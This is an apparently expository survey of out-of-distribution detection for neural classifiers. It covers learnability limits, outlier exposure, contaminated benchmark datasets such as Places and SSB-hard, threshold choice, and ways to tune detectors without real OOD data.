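An algorithm that trains only on data from N(0, 1) has to choose the same score whether the OOD data will come from N(2, 1) or N(−2, 1). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score can average more than 0.855 over the two, while the best score for each one alone reaches 0.921. However much ID data the algorithm trains on, its score will therefore fall at least 0.066 short of the best on one of them.

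Overlap between the distributions is one cause of failure, so Fang and colleagues next considered the family of all problems without overlap. Detection is often unlearnable there too. For AUROC, they proved this under two conditions. First, for every input, the class must contain a score that ranks it as more likely to be OOD than all other inputs. Many networks meet this condition. Second, the number of possible inputs must be at least

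(28d + 14) log(14d + 7),

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. An image of CIFAR-10's size has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images. No network that anyone could build is flexible enough to escape the second condition.

Detection is learnable when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap and there are few enough possible inputs. The detector can memorise the inputs in its training set and flag everything else, and its false alarms disappear as the training set grows to include nearly everything the ID distribution produces. For photographs, this would take an impractically large number of examples.

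Restricting the family gives more useful guarantees. Fang and colleagues found that if there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, a detector can be learned under average error exactly when the family is "compatible". This means that for each ID distribution, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the best performance on both the ID data and every OOD distribution that the family pairs with it. N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1) prevent this because the best detector for one does badly on the other.

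Requiring a minimum gap between ID and OOD inputs is also sufficient, given a suitable class of detectors. Fang and colleagues formalise far-OOD detection this way. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples then works in the limit of infinite training data, provided that the input space is closed and bounded and the classifier can learn the ID task. As training data accumulates, almost every new ID input will have a very close neighbour in the training set, while OOD inputs stay at least the width of the gap away. But photographs can have thousands of pixels, so the training set may have to be enormous before new ID photographs have such close neighbours.

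Near-OOD inputs, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, may overlap with the in-distribution data, and Fang and colleagues leave open when it is feasible to detect them. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

This pessimism comes partly from requiring a single rate of improvement for the whole family. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) lets the necessary amount of ID data depend on the problem, and several of the negative results then become positive. This does not help with N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1), where the shortfall remains even with unlimited ID data.

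### What a detector loses by not seeing OOD data

Li and colleagues estimated the best that any detector could do with features from networks trained on ImageNet. They used four networks, with ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist as OOD data. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on both ID and OOD features and measured its AUROC on new examples of both. Detectors would not normally have the OOD features for training. On the more difficult OOD datasets, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups, so the networks had not learned some of the differences needed to tell them apart.

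A second experiment measured how much performance a detector loses when the useful features aren't known in advance. The Mahalanobis detector scores an input by the distance of its features from the nearest class average, after adjusting for how the features vary and correlate in the ID data. Li and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the ID and OOD features together to find the directions in which they vary most. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. It closed almost the whole gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers among the four networks.

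The useful directions differed between OOD datasets. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images but significantly worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs. Tuning a detector on the wrong OOD data can therefore leave it worse than an untuned one.

Larger models reduced these losses but did not remove them. Li and colleagues compared twelve models. On features from the largest, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect with ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data. For every model, the best of six standard detectors scored below the oracle, and using OOD data to choose the directions recovered much of the difference.

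Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible. The oracle is a linear classifier, which can only separate groups with a flat boundary, so a more flexible classifier might do better with the same features. The comparison with the standard detectors is more reliable, because the oracle's performance shows that the features contain usable information that those detectors missed.

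### Training on outliers

If knowledge of the OOD data is so valuable, an obvious response is to train on some. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors with an additional dataset of outliers, in the hope that they would learn to recognise other kinds of OOD input too. For a classifier with K classes, the loss is

average over ID data of −log f_y(x) + λ · average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ log f_k(x),

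where f_k(x) is the predicted probability of class k, y is the correct class, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the usual training loss. The second is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With two classes, an outlier contributes 0.69 to this average if the prediction is (0.5, 0.5) and 1.20 if it is (0.9, 0.1).

One can work out what a perfectly flexible classifier would learn from this loss. If r is the density of the training outliers at x divided by the ID density, the loss is lowest when

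f_y(x) = (p(y | x) + λr/K) / (1 + λr).

Outlier exposure makes a classifier's confidence depend on r, the ratio of the training outliers' density to the ID density at an input. For example, with two classes and an outlier loss weight λ of 0.5, an input that would certainly be a cat if it were ID gets a predicted cat probability of 0.998 when r is 0.01, 0.83 when r is 1 and 0.58 when r is 10. But the OOD inputs that arrive later may differ from the training outliers. Where neither the ID data nor the outliers have any density, the loss doesn't constrain the prediction, which then depends on how the network happens to generalise.

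Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure significantly improved detection on language tasks and on small and large image datasets. It also reduced the tendency of generative models to give images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. But someone has to find suitable outliers, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that this means scraping, curating or downloading data unlike the training set.

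Another option is to add an "other" class, so that a cat-dog classifier can label an image "neither". The probability of this class also increases with the likelihood ratio for the training outliers. Li and colleagues consider the extra class the most natural correction, because it gives the classifier a correct label for an aeroplane. But "other" has to cover everything else in the world, and Shafaei and colleagues thought the biggest obstacle was how much more complex a model would need to be to capture that variety.

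Prior Networks use outliers to train an explicit estimate of uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) introduced these networks, which output a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With two classes, it is the beta distribution from the animal shelter example. Training pushes the network towards a sharp distribution around the correct class for ID inputs, and towards a flat one, where all sets of class probabilities are equally likely, for outliers.

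A flat distribution, like the shelter's estimate for the iguana, has high mutual information, while a sharp one around (0.5, 0.5), like the estimate for dogs, has almost none. A Prior Network can represent the difference between an unfamiliar input and an ambiguous one in a single pass, whereas an ensemble needs several networks. The 2018 paper calls the uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar input "distributional uncertainty" and distinguishes it from uncertainty about the network's weights.

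Prior Networks detected OOD inputs better than Monte Carlo dropout did in experiments with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. However, the comparison favours Prior Networks because, unlike dropout, they require OOD examples in training. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) points out that samples from the true OOD distribution are unavailable, so the standard solution is to substitute another real dataset.

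Some later methods do not need OOD data for training, and the survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) sorts the variants by whether they do. In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) argue that a reasonable OOD dataset is hard to define in most applications. Their network, which predicts numbers instead of classes, outputs a measure of the evidence for each prediction. The loss includes a penalty equal to the size of the error multiplied by the evidence, so the network learns to output low evidence where it makes mistakes. They trained it to estimate distances in photographs of indoor scenes, but still needed OOD data to test its uncertainty. On pictures of outdoor driving, its uncertainty rose about as much as that of ensembles and dropout.

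### When new inputs differ from the training outliers

Training a detector on the wrong OOD data can make it worse than one trained on ID data alone. Suppose the ID data comes from N(0, 1) and a classifier is trained to separate it from outliers drawn from N(2, 1). A perfectly trained classifier will rank inputs by x. Its AUROC is 0.92 if later OOD inputs also come from N(2, 1), but only 0.08 if they come from N(−2, 1). A density model fitted only to the ID data scores 0.86 in both cases.

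Li and colleagues tested the added class on real images. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "other" class, and then tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other" because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An experiment with only two kinds of outlier doesn't show how well a large and varied collection would work, but it does show that such a detector fails on outliers that are closer to the training classes than to the example outliers.

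They also tested outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 with a much broader set of outlier images. Detection improved on most of the OOD datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photographs. The training also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and by more than 10% on covariate-shifted ones, such as blurry or noisy pictures of the same ten classes. The network had learned to make uncertain predictions on a wide range of unfamiliar images, including some that it could otherwise have classified correctly. For an engineer who wants a blurry dog to be labeled "dog", the lost accuracy could outweigh the better detection.

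How a detector uses outliers also affects how well it generalises. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) compares two approaches on a two-dimensional example. Ordinary classification of normal data against outliers generalises well if the outliers represent all the anomalies that will occur, but not if they are skewed towards one kind. Using the outliers while learning a compact region around the normal data generalises well in both cases. This second approach also assumes that anything outside the region is anomalous, much as the score |x| treats both sides of the ID data alike. The paper warns that outlier exposure still has difficulty when normal data is highly diverse or anomalies are subtle.

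### Can outliers teach a model what it does not know?

Researchers disagree about whether training on outliers can properly increase epistemic uncertainty. In Bayesian inference, a training example normally adds information. In a Gaussian process, for example, another observation never raises the variance anywhere. Wang and Aitchison therefore doubt that raising epistemic uncertainty at outliers is possible or even desirable (*Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, 2021).

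They argue that the uncertainty about an outlier is aleatoric. If someone must decide whether a picture of a radio shows a cat or a dog, the only reasonable response is to answer at random, because the question makes no sense however much the person knows about radios.

Wang and Aitchison turn this into a model of how people build datasets. Several annotators label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If p_y is the probability that one annotator chooses class y, the probability that S annotators fail to agree is

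1 − Σ p_y^S.

The probability that ten annotators don't all choose the same class is 0.10 when the class probabilities are (0.99, 0.01), 0.65 when they are (0.9, 0.1) and 0.998 when they are (0.5, 0.5). An outlier counts as an image on which the annotators disagreed, so it has a proper likelihood for updating the network's weights by Bayes' rule. The images that annotators rejected are not available, so Wang and Aitchison used small ImageNet pictures instead.

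They compared this method with an ordinary Bayesian neural network, which saw no outliers, and with standard outlier exposure. The figures are AUROCs.

| ID data | OOD data | Bayesian network | Outlier exposure | Wang and Aitchison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.904 | 0.933 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.760 | 0.752 | 0.851 |
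| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.810 | 0.779 | 0.897 |

The method that combines outliers with uncertainty about the weights also did best on artificial noise and blobs. The Bayesian network, which used no outliers, did better than standard outlier exposure in three of the four rows, so access to outliers alone does not guarantee an advantage. The combined method's gains over the Bayesian network suggest that outliers can still help when used with weight uncertainty.

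Prior Networks are based on the opposite view, that an outlier is a case of missing knowledge. But they output a flat distribution on outliers because the training target requires it, not because data is scarce. Training on more outliers of the same kind makes the network output the flat distribution more reliably, whereas epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense should fall as data accumulates.

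The disagreement matters in practice for ensembles. If outlier exposure teaches every member to predict (0.5, 0.5) for aeroplanes, the averaged prediction has maximum entropy, but the mutual information is zero because the members agree completely. A detector based on entropy would then flag the aeroplanes, while one based on mutual information would rank them as the most familiar inputs.

Wang and Aitchison's argument is convincing for semantic shift, where none of the available labels is right. They restrict it to such inputs and acknowledge that other OOD images have a well-defined label. An unfamiliar picture of a dog, for example, has a correct label that the network could learn from more data. The network's uncertainty about that picture is therefore epistemic, and training it to answer at random would teach it something false.

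## How much do results depend on the out-of-distribution data chosen?

The same classifier can do very well or very poorly at OOD detection, depending on the OOD data in the test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L, an accurate ImageNet classifier, on 15 sets of OOD images and reported the best result from 21 detectors for each set. These best FPR95 values ranged from 1.2% on photographs of plants to 65.0% on images that human labellers had once mistaken for ImageNet objects.

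### Why suitable data are scarce

Ideally, engineers would test a detector on the OOD inputs it will receive after deployment, but they rarely know what these will be. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, add that collecting realistic examples can be costly, sensitive or infeasible, and that the examples may not cover every input the detector could receive. Collecting some examples would also be unsafe. For instance, a car maker can't stage real accidents to photograph them.

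The shortage can be severe in medicine. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) mentions a skin lesion classifier that may meet a different skin condition, or a photograph with no lesion. Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 patients a year and wants to know how often its detector would miss a condition that affects one patient in 20,000. A miss rate measured on n images has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n), so even with 25 cases the 95% margin of error could be about 20 percentage points either way. The clinic would see one case every two years on average, so collecting 25 would take about 50 years. Hospitals could pool their cases, but they would have to share patients' photographs, and the pooled data would cover only the conditions that someone had thought to ask about.

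What counts as OOD also depends on the model. If the clinic retrains its classifier to recognise the rare condition, photographs of that condition become ID and can no longer serve as OOD data. The best detector tested in *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) was built on a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It wrongly accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals as ID, and the classifier often labelled them as sea lions. Fur seals were ID for a similar network trained on ImageNet-21K, which includes them among its about 21,000 classes, and that network labelled 92% of the photographs correctly.

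### What "unseen" means for models trained on the web

Vision–language models learn from huge numbers of images and captions from the internet. To classify an image, the user supplies a list of class names, and the model picks the one that best matches. The training data may have included fur seals and every other object in an OOD test set, and outsiders can't check this unless the developer publishes the data.

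Rozumnyi and colleagues gave eight vision–language models the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and counted an image as OOD if its object was not on that list, regardless of what the model had learned. SigLIP 2, one of the strongest of the eight, had an FPR95 of 71.8% with its best detector that used only those names. Another kind of detector also compares the image with names outside the list and flags it if those match better. With this kind, the FPR95 fell to 51.3% when a language model suggested 20 similar things for each ImageNet class as extra names, and to 6.0% when the researchers supplied the correct names of the OOD objects.

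Nobody could reach the last figure in deployment, because it requires knowing the OOD classes in advance. But it means SigLIP 2 could already distinguish most of these objects from ImageNet's classes. Its errors came mainly from an incomplete list of names rather than a lack of training data, so they are poor evidence about its epistemic uncertainty.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K generally improved detection, but not noticeably more for the OOD classes that ImageNet-21K contains than for the others. Earlier exposure to a class therefore doesn't necessarily make it easier to detect.

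### Borrowing another dataset

Researchers usually take an existing dataset and treat it as OOD. For years, a standard test was to train a network on CIFAR-10 and see whether it could detect images of house numbers as OOD. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) called the choice of such pairs relatively arbitrary and saw no guarantee that the results would carry over to real use. The test had also become too easy, since a vision transformer had reached an AUROC above 0.995.

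The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) brought many methods and datasets into one framework. Its near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in their classes, while its far-OOD sets also have an obviously different style. Version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 40 methods and adds larger tests. It also specifies separate tuning sets. Its main tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use these datasets:

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Tuning set |
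|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 other Tiny ImageNet images |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 other OpenImage-O images |

No method did best in every comparison. The next table gives AUROCs for the largest softmax probability and two newer detectors, KNN and ASH. KNN measures the distance from an input's features to those of its nearest training examples, and ASH removes most of a network's weaker activations before computing a score.

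| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH was the worst of the three methods on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. The two tests also used different networks, so the datasets may not be the only cause of the change in ranking.

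The choice of OOD data matters in training too. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 200 ImageNet classes and used images from the other 800 as OOD examples for outlier exposure. Detecting OOD inputs by an ordinary classifier's largest probability gave an AUROC of 0.833 on near-OOD data and 0.901 on far-OOD data. Outlier exposure raised the first to 0.848 but lowered the second to 0.890.

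### Known objects in supposedly unknown images

An existing dataset used as OOD data may contain objects that the classifier has learned. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked a dozen datasets that researchers had used as OOD data for ImageNet. They inspected 400 random images from each and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Supposed OOD set | Images with an ID object |
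|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap was in the labels. Places has a class for hayfields, for example, and ImageNet has one for hay. In other cases the picture happened to contain an in-distribution object, such as a zebra in a photograph that Textures labels "striped".

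Better classifiers can score worse on these images. In a photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class, so its confidence was high and this counted as a failure to detect an OOD image. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for a detection. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points with the largest probability as the score, and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis detector. Contamination had therefore also made the difference between the two detectors look smaller.

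A low error rate on a contaminated set can be a bad sign. If 59.5% of the images in Places contain ID objects, a detector that accepts 95% of such images will have an FPR95 of at least 57%. Yet the best detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried on Places had an FPR95 of 25.3%. Unless the sample of 400 was misleading, that detector rejected more than half of the images that contain ImageNet objects. It may have relied on the overall look of the photographs, since those in Places show scenery and most in ImageNet show a single object.

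To avoid contamination, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They checked each of its 5,879 images by hand and sorted them into 64 OOD classes. OpenOOD v1.5 uses both NINCO and SSB-hard as near-OOD sets, but ID objects are common in SSB-hard. Zhang and colleagues chose ImageNet's near-OOD sets by how badly detectors did on them, so some of SSB-hard's apparent difficulty may come from contamination.

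### New classes or new styles?

Even a clean set of new classes may differ from the ID data in other ways, such as the camera, the source or the kind of scene. A detector can then do well by using these differences instead of the objects. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues left two older test sets out of their benchmark because obvious artifacts in the images made detection trivial.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to isolate semantic shift. They took 31,807 images of 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, whose creators had collected its images in the same way as ImageNet's. They left out every class of living thing, because the labels for these overlap in confusing ways, and removed ambiguous classes by hand. They then tested detectors on 13 networks and averaged the AUROCs. Four of the detectors scored as follows:

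| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Largest raw output | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 |

The three newer detectors beat the largest probability by 3.3 to 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O, but had almost no advantage on ImageNet-OOD. Much of the apparent progress in detecting new classes may therefore have come from detecting other differences between datasets.

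In another test, nine detectors had to separate ImageNet-OOD from sketches of ImageNet's own classes. All nine had an AUROC below 0.5, so they tended to rate a sketch of a known object as more OOD than a photograph of a new one. The detector that uses the largest predicted probability had an AUROC of 0.464, and ViM had 0.318. Whether this is an error depends on whether covariate shift counts as OOD, but either way an engineer needs to know which kind of change a detector responds to.

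The same researchers also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing that could distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so the AUROC should have been 0.5. It was close to that for ImageNet-OOD, but well above 0.5 for blurred images and well below it for noisy ones. A detector can therefore separate two datasets by their blur or noise without using anything the network has learned.

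Rozumnyi and colleagues reduced the difference in style further by taking their OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier relabelling project had been unable to assign 2,597 images in that set to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators examined these images with reverse image search and other aids. They judged 655 to be OOD, found an ImageNet object in 962, and could not decide on the other 980. The 655 OOD images are unusually hard because each had once passed a human check as an example of an ImageNet class. The FPR95 of 65.0% therefore describes performance on confusing images and should not be read as an estimate for new objects in general.

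### Testing on a third dataset

A detector may also learn to recognise one particular OOD dataset instead of OOD inputs in general. In 2018, Shafaei and colleagues designed a test for this that uses three datasets. The first supplies the ID data, the second supplies OOD examples for training the detector or choosing its threshold, and the third supplies different OOD examples used only in the final test. They ran each method on 308 combinations of three datasets and compared the results with those from 46 ordinary pairs, which use the same OOD dataset for tuning and testing. Half of the test images were OOD, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

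An ordinary classifier trained to separate the first dataset from the second was almost perfect on new images from those two, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the third dataset. In general, the more freely a method could adapt to the second dataset, the more the two-dataset test overstated its accuracy. ODIN did best on larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

These results come from old networks and datasets, but the problem they exposed persisted. According to Zhang and colleagues, several early papers, including the one that introduced ODIN, used the test images to choose their settings. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both the OOD training data and the test data. Version 1.5 keeps the classes for training, tuning and testing separate, but its tuning images still come from the same collections as some of its test images. This makes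 it a weaker check than one with a completely different third dataset.

### The tuning set can change the ranking

Many recent detectors have settings to tune, such as the level at which to cut off large activations. When Mondal and colleagues tuned several leading detectors on different OOD datasets from OpenOOD, the detectors' FPR95 varied enough to change which one performed best.

They also compared two artificial tuning sets, one of random noise and one of adversarial images, which are ID images changed slightly to mislead the network. The table gives AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 as the OOD test data. ReAct, VRA and PLF all reshape a network's activations before computing a score.

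| Detector | Number of settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| ReAct | 1 | 0.858 | 0.855 |
| PLF | 7 | 0.825 | 0.847 |
| ASH | 1 | 0.742 | 0.770 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.718 | 0.857 |

VRA ranked last of the five methods when tuned on noise and second when tuned on adversarial images. Chance may explain part of this change, because VRA's results after tuning on noise varied a lot between training runs. The effect is clearer for PLF on a CIFAR-100 network with handwritten digits as the OOD data. PLF had an AUROC of 0.518, hardly better than guessing, when tuned on noise and 0.766 when tuned on adversarial images.

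A ranking of detectors therefore depends partly on the data used to tune them. The two detectors with the most settings, VRA and PLF, were generally the most sensitive to the choice of tuning data. Mondal and colleagues suggest that such detectors overfit to the artificial images, and propose tuning on held-out training classes instead.

### Why a good AUROC doesn't supply a threshold

A deployed detector must use the same threshold for every input. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where to set that threshold or whether it will work for different kinds of OOD input.

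Suppose a detector's scores follow N(0, 1) for ID inputs, N(4, 1) for one OOD dataset and N(2, 1) for another. The AUROCs are 0.998 and 0.921, both of which look good. To catch 95% of the first OOD dataset, an engineer would set the threshold at 2.36, which wrongly flags about 1% of ID inputs. But that threshold catches only 36% of the second dataset. To catch 95% of it, the engineer would have to lower the threshold to 0.36, which wrongly flags 36% of ID inputs.

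Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise benchmarks for hiding this problem by treating each pair of datasets as a separate task, often with its own threshold. The threshold for FPR95 stays the same for every OOD dataset, but in Zhang and colleagues' version of FPR95 it changes with the OOD data.

A perfect AUROC guarantees only that some threshold separates the two groups in the test. If all ID scores are below 0.49 and all OOD scores are above 0.51, a small shift in the scores could cause many errors. If the groups lie below 0.2 and above 0.8, the scores can shift further before a threshold of 0.5 causes errors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure that averages the false-alarm and miss rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which favors detectors with a wide gap. Lower is better, and two imaginary detectors with perfect AUROCs scored 0.05 and 0.43.

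But a detector can also improve its result on this measure by stretching its scores, without changing any decision it could make, as the measure's designers acknowledge. Their other recommendation, which is more useful in practice, is to choose one threshold from ID data or a separate OOD tuning set and keep it for every OOD dataset in the final test.

### What shared benchmarks can establish

A shared benchmark, even a flawed one, is better than a different test in every paper. Before OpenOOD, papers differed in their datasets, terminology and how they tuned their methods, so readers often couldn't tell whether a new detector was better or had just been given an easier test. When detectors are tested with the same network, images and tuning rules, readers can at least compare AUROC scores to see which did better under those conditions.

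Some evidence also suggests that results carry over from one test to another. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated their comparison on cleaned samples of 11 older OOD sets. Individual results varied, but the conclusions about models and detectors resembled those from NINCO. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues tested models on OOD images from an image generator and found that those that did well also did well on the usual benchmarks, and vice versa. Such agreement makes it less likely that a result is specific to one dataset, but it doesn't show that either test resembles what a deployed system will encounter.

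Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple artificial images that any good detector should flag. A modern convolutional network with the Mahalanobis detector did well on NINCO but accepted every plain black, white and grey image, which a broken or covered camera could easily produce. One such failure is enough to refute a claim that a detector is generally reliable, but a high score supports only the claim that it works on inputs like those in the test.

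For this reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing results for each OOD class as well as the average. Their best detector on NINCO wrongly accepted 84% of the doughnut pictures, often mistaking them for bagels. An engineer building a system for a bakery would not see this in an average over 64 classes.

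## What can be done when no out-of-distribution data exists?

An engineer with no OOD data can withhold part of the training data and treat it as OOD, make artificial inputs, or study the unlabelled inputs that arrive after deployment. Each substitute relies on an assumption about what the real OOD inputs will be like.

### Withholding classes

Mondal and colleagues, who showed that the choice of tuning set can change which detector ranks best, also proposed a way to tune a detector using only the network's own training data:

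1. Pick M of the training classes at random and train a new copy of the network on the other classes. The withheld classes are OOD for this copy.
2. Draw several tuning sets, each with equal numbers of ID images and images from the withheld classes.
3. Repeat both steps with other random choices of M classes.
4. Find the detector settings with the highest average AUROC over all the networks and tuning sets.
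5. Do this for several values of M, and keep the value whose settings do best on freshly drawn tuning sets.
6. Use those settings with the original network, trained on every class.

Averaging makes the result depend less on which classes are withheld. The choice of M is a compromise, because withholding few classes gives little variety, while withholding many produces networks that differ too much from the original. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues withheld one to five classes, with ten random choices for each number, so they trained 50 extra networks. They found this manageable for image classifiers but warn that it could require a lot of computation for large language models.

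They compared the method with tuning on the OOD images that OpenOOD supplies. The table gives AUROCs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near-OOD, supplied images | CIFAR-10 near-OOD, withheld classes | ImageNet far-OOD, supplied images | ImageNet far-OOD, withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.926 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.780 | 0.957 | 0.953 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.899 |
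| PLF | 0.897 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.919 |
| VRA | 0.889 | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.919 |

Mondal and colleagues call the results generally comparable, which is fair for KNN but generous for PLF. PLF's AUROC on CIFAR-10 near-OOD data fell from 0.897 to 0.868, which means the share of ID–OOD pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 10.3% to 13.3%.

Mondal and colleagues expected withheld classes to prepare a detector for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, because they are difficult examples close to the ID data. Across all five detectors and four ID datasets, tuning on withheld classes beat tuning on supplied images in 12 of 20 near-OOD comparisons, but in only 4 of 20 far-OOD ones. However, the supplied images come from the same collections as some of the test images, an advantage that a team facing unknown inputs would not have.

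Performance on withheld classes is also an imperfect guide to how many classes to withhold. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the procedure withheld 10 classes for PLF, which gave an average AUROC of 0.871, but withholding 30 would have given 0.880.

Using withheld classes as OOD data assumes that future OOD inputs will differ from the training data in the way that one class differs from another. Withheld classes usually share their cameras, backgrounds and image processing with the rest of the dataset, so they can't prepare a detector for images from a broken camera. The method also needs enough classes. If an engineer withholds cats from a cat-dog classifier, only dogs remain, and a classifier needs at least two classes to distinguish.

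### Splitting the data by a known factor

An engineer can split data by place, date or composition when a model predicts a number and so has no classes to withhold. *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks* (Bigi, Chong and colleagues, 2024) does this with a standard dataset of Californian house prices. The houses fall into two fairly distinct groups by distance from the ocean. The researchers trained a network on the inland houses and withheld those near the coast.

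Their uncertainty estimate treats the network's last layer as a linear regression on its features. The variance at a new input is

α² fᵀ(FᵀF + ς²I)⁻¹f,

where f holds the input's features, F holds the features of all the training inputs, ς² is a small constant, and α² sets the overall scale. The variance is large when f points in a direction that the training data barely covers. Bigi and colleagues set α² using inland houses only. The estimated errors were notably higher for the coastal houses, and they matched the actual errors well in both groups.

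The comparison with actual errors is possible because the withheld houses have known prices. None of the classifier's labels is correct for a photograph from a new class, so a test on new classes can show only whether the detector flags the photographs. The error on a house price still differs from the regret, which is the part of the error that the best possible predictor would avoid.

Splitting data by a known factor doesn't always produce a difficult test. In *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the formation energy of materials, leaving out every compound that contained either fluorine or iron. The table gives the mean absolute error in electronvolts per atom.

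| Element left out | Error on ID test data | Error on compounds with the element |
|---|---|---|
| Fluorine | 0.036 | 1.091 |
| Iron | 0.037 | 0.064 |

Leaving out fluorine made the error on the withheld compounds about 30 times the ID error, whereas leaving out iron made it less than twice the ID error. Dale and colleagues chose these elements because earlier work had shown that this kind of model generalises to iron but not to fluorine, and they describe the iron compounds as approximately ID. A detector may be correct not to flag the iron compounds, because the network's predictions for them are still good.

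The fluorine split also showed that an ensemble of five networks had error bars too small to reach the correct values for fluorine compounds, even though it was more uncertain about them than about ID compounds. ID data could not have revealed this problem. Rescaling the uncertainty to match the errors on ID data did not reliably fix it and sometimes made the OOD estimates worse. The good match that Bigi and colleagues found on coastal houses may therefore not hold under a larger shift.

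Using several splits reduces the risk of choosing an unrepresentative one. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) held out single elements, whole rows and columns of the periodic table, and types of crystal structure. But each split tests only a change that someone has thought of and recorded, so a split by distance from the ocean would not show how a model performs in a house price crash.

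### Noise and perturbed images

Random noise is the cheapest artificial input. Mondal and colleagues drew each pixel from a normal distribution with a mean of 128, the middle of the brightness range, and tried three standard deviations. For their adversarial images, they changed every pixel of an ID image slightly in the direction that increased the classifier's loss:

new image = image + ε · sign(gradient of the loss).

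Withheld classes seem most useful for tuning detectors with many settings. Tuning on them beat tuning on both kinds of artificial image in 22 of 27 tests for PLF, which has seven settings, in 17 for VRA, which has three, and in just 4 for ASH, which has one. (Mondal and colleagues write that PLF won all five tests with one of the ImageNet networks, but their table shows three.)

Tuning on noise sometimes worked better than tuning on withheld classes. On an ImageNet network with textures as the OOD data, PLF had an AUROC of 0.954 with noise and 0.903 with withheld classes. Noise is a reasonable substitute for OOD data if the expected OOD inputs, such as the output of a faulty sensor, lack recognisable objects. However, a detector that rejects noise can still accept all images of an unfamiliar object, such as a fur seal.

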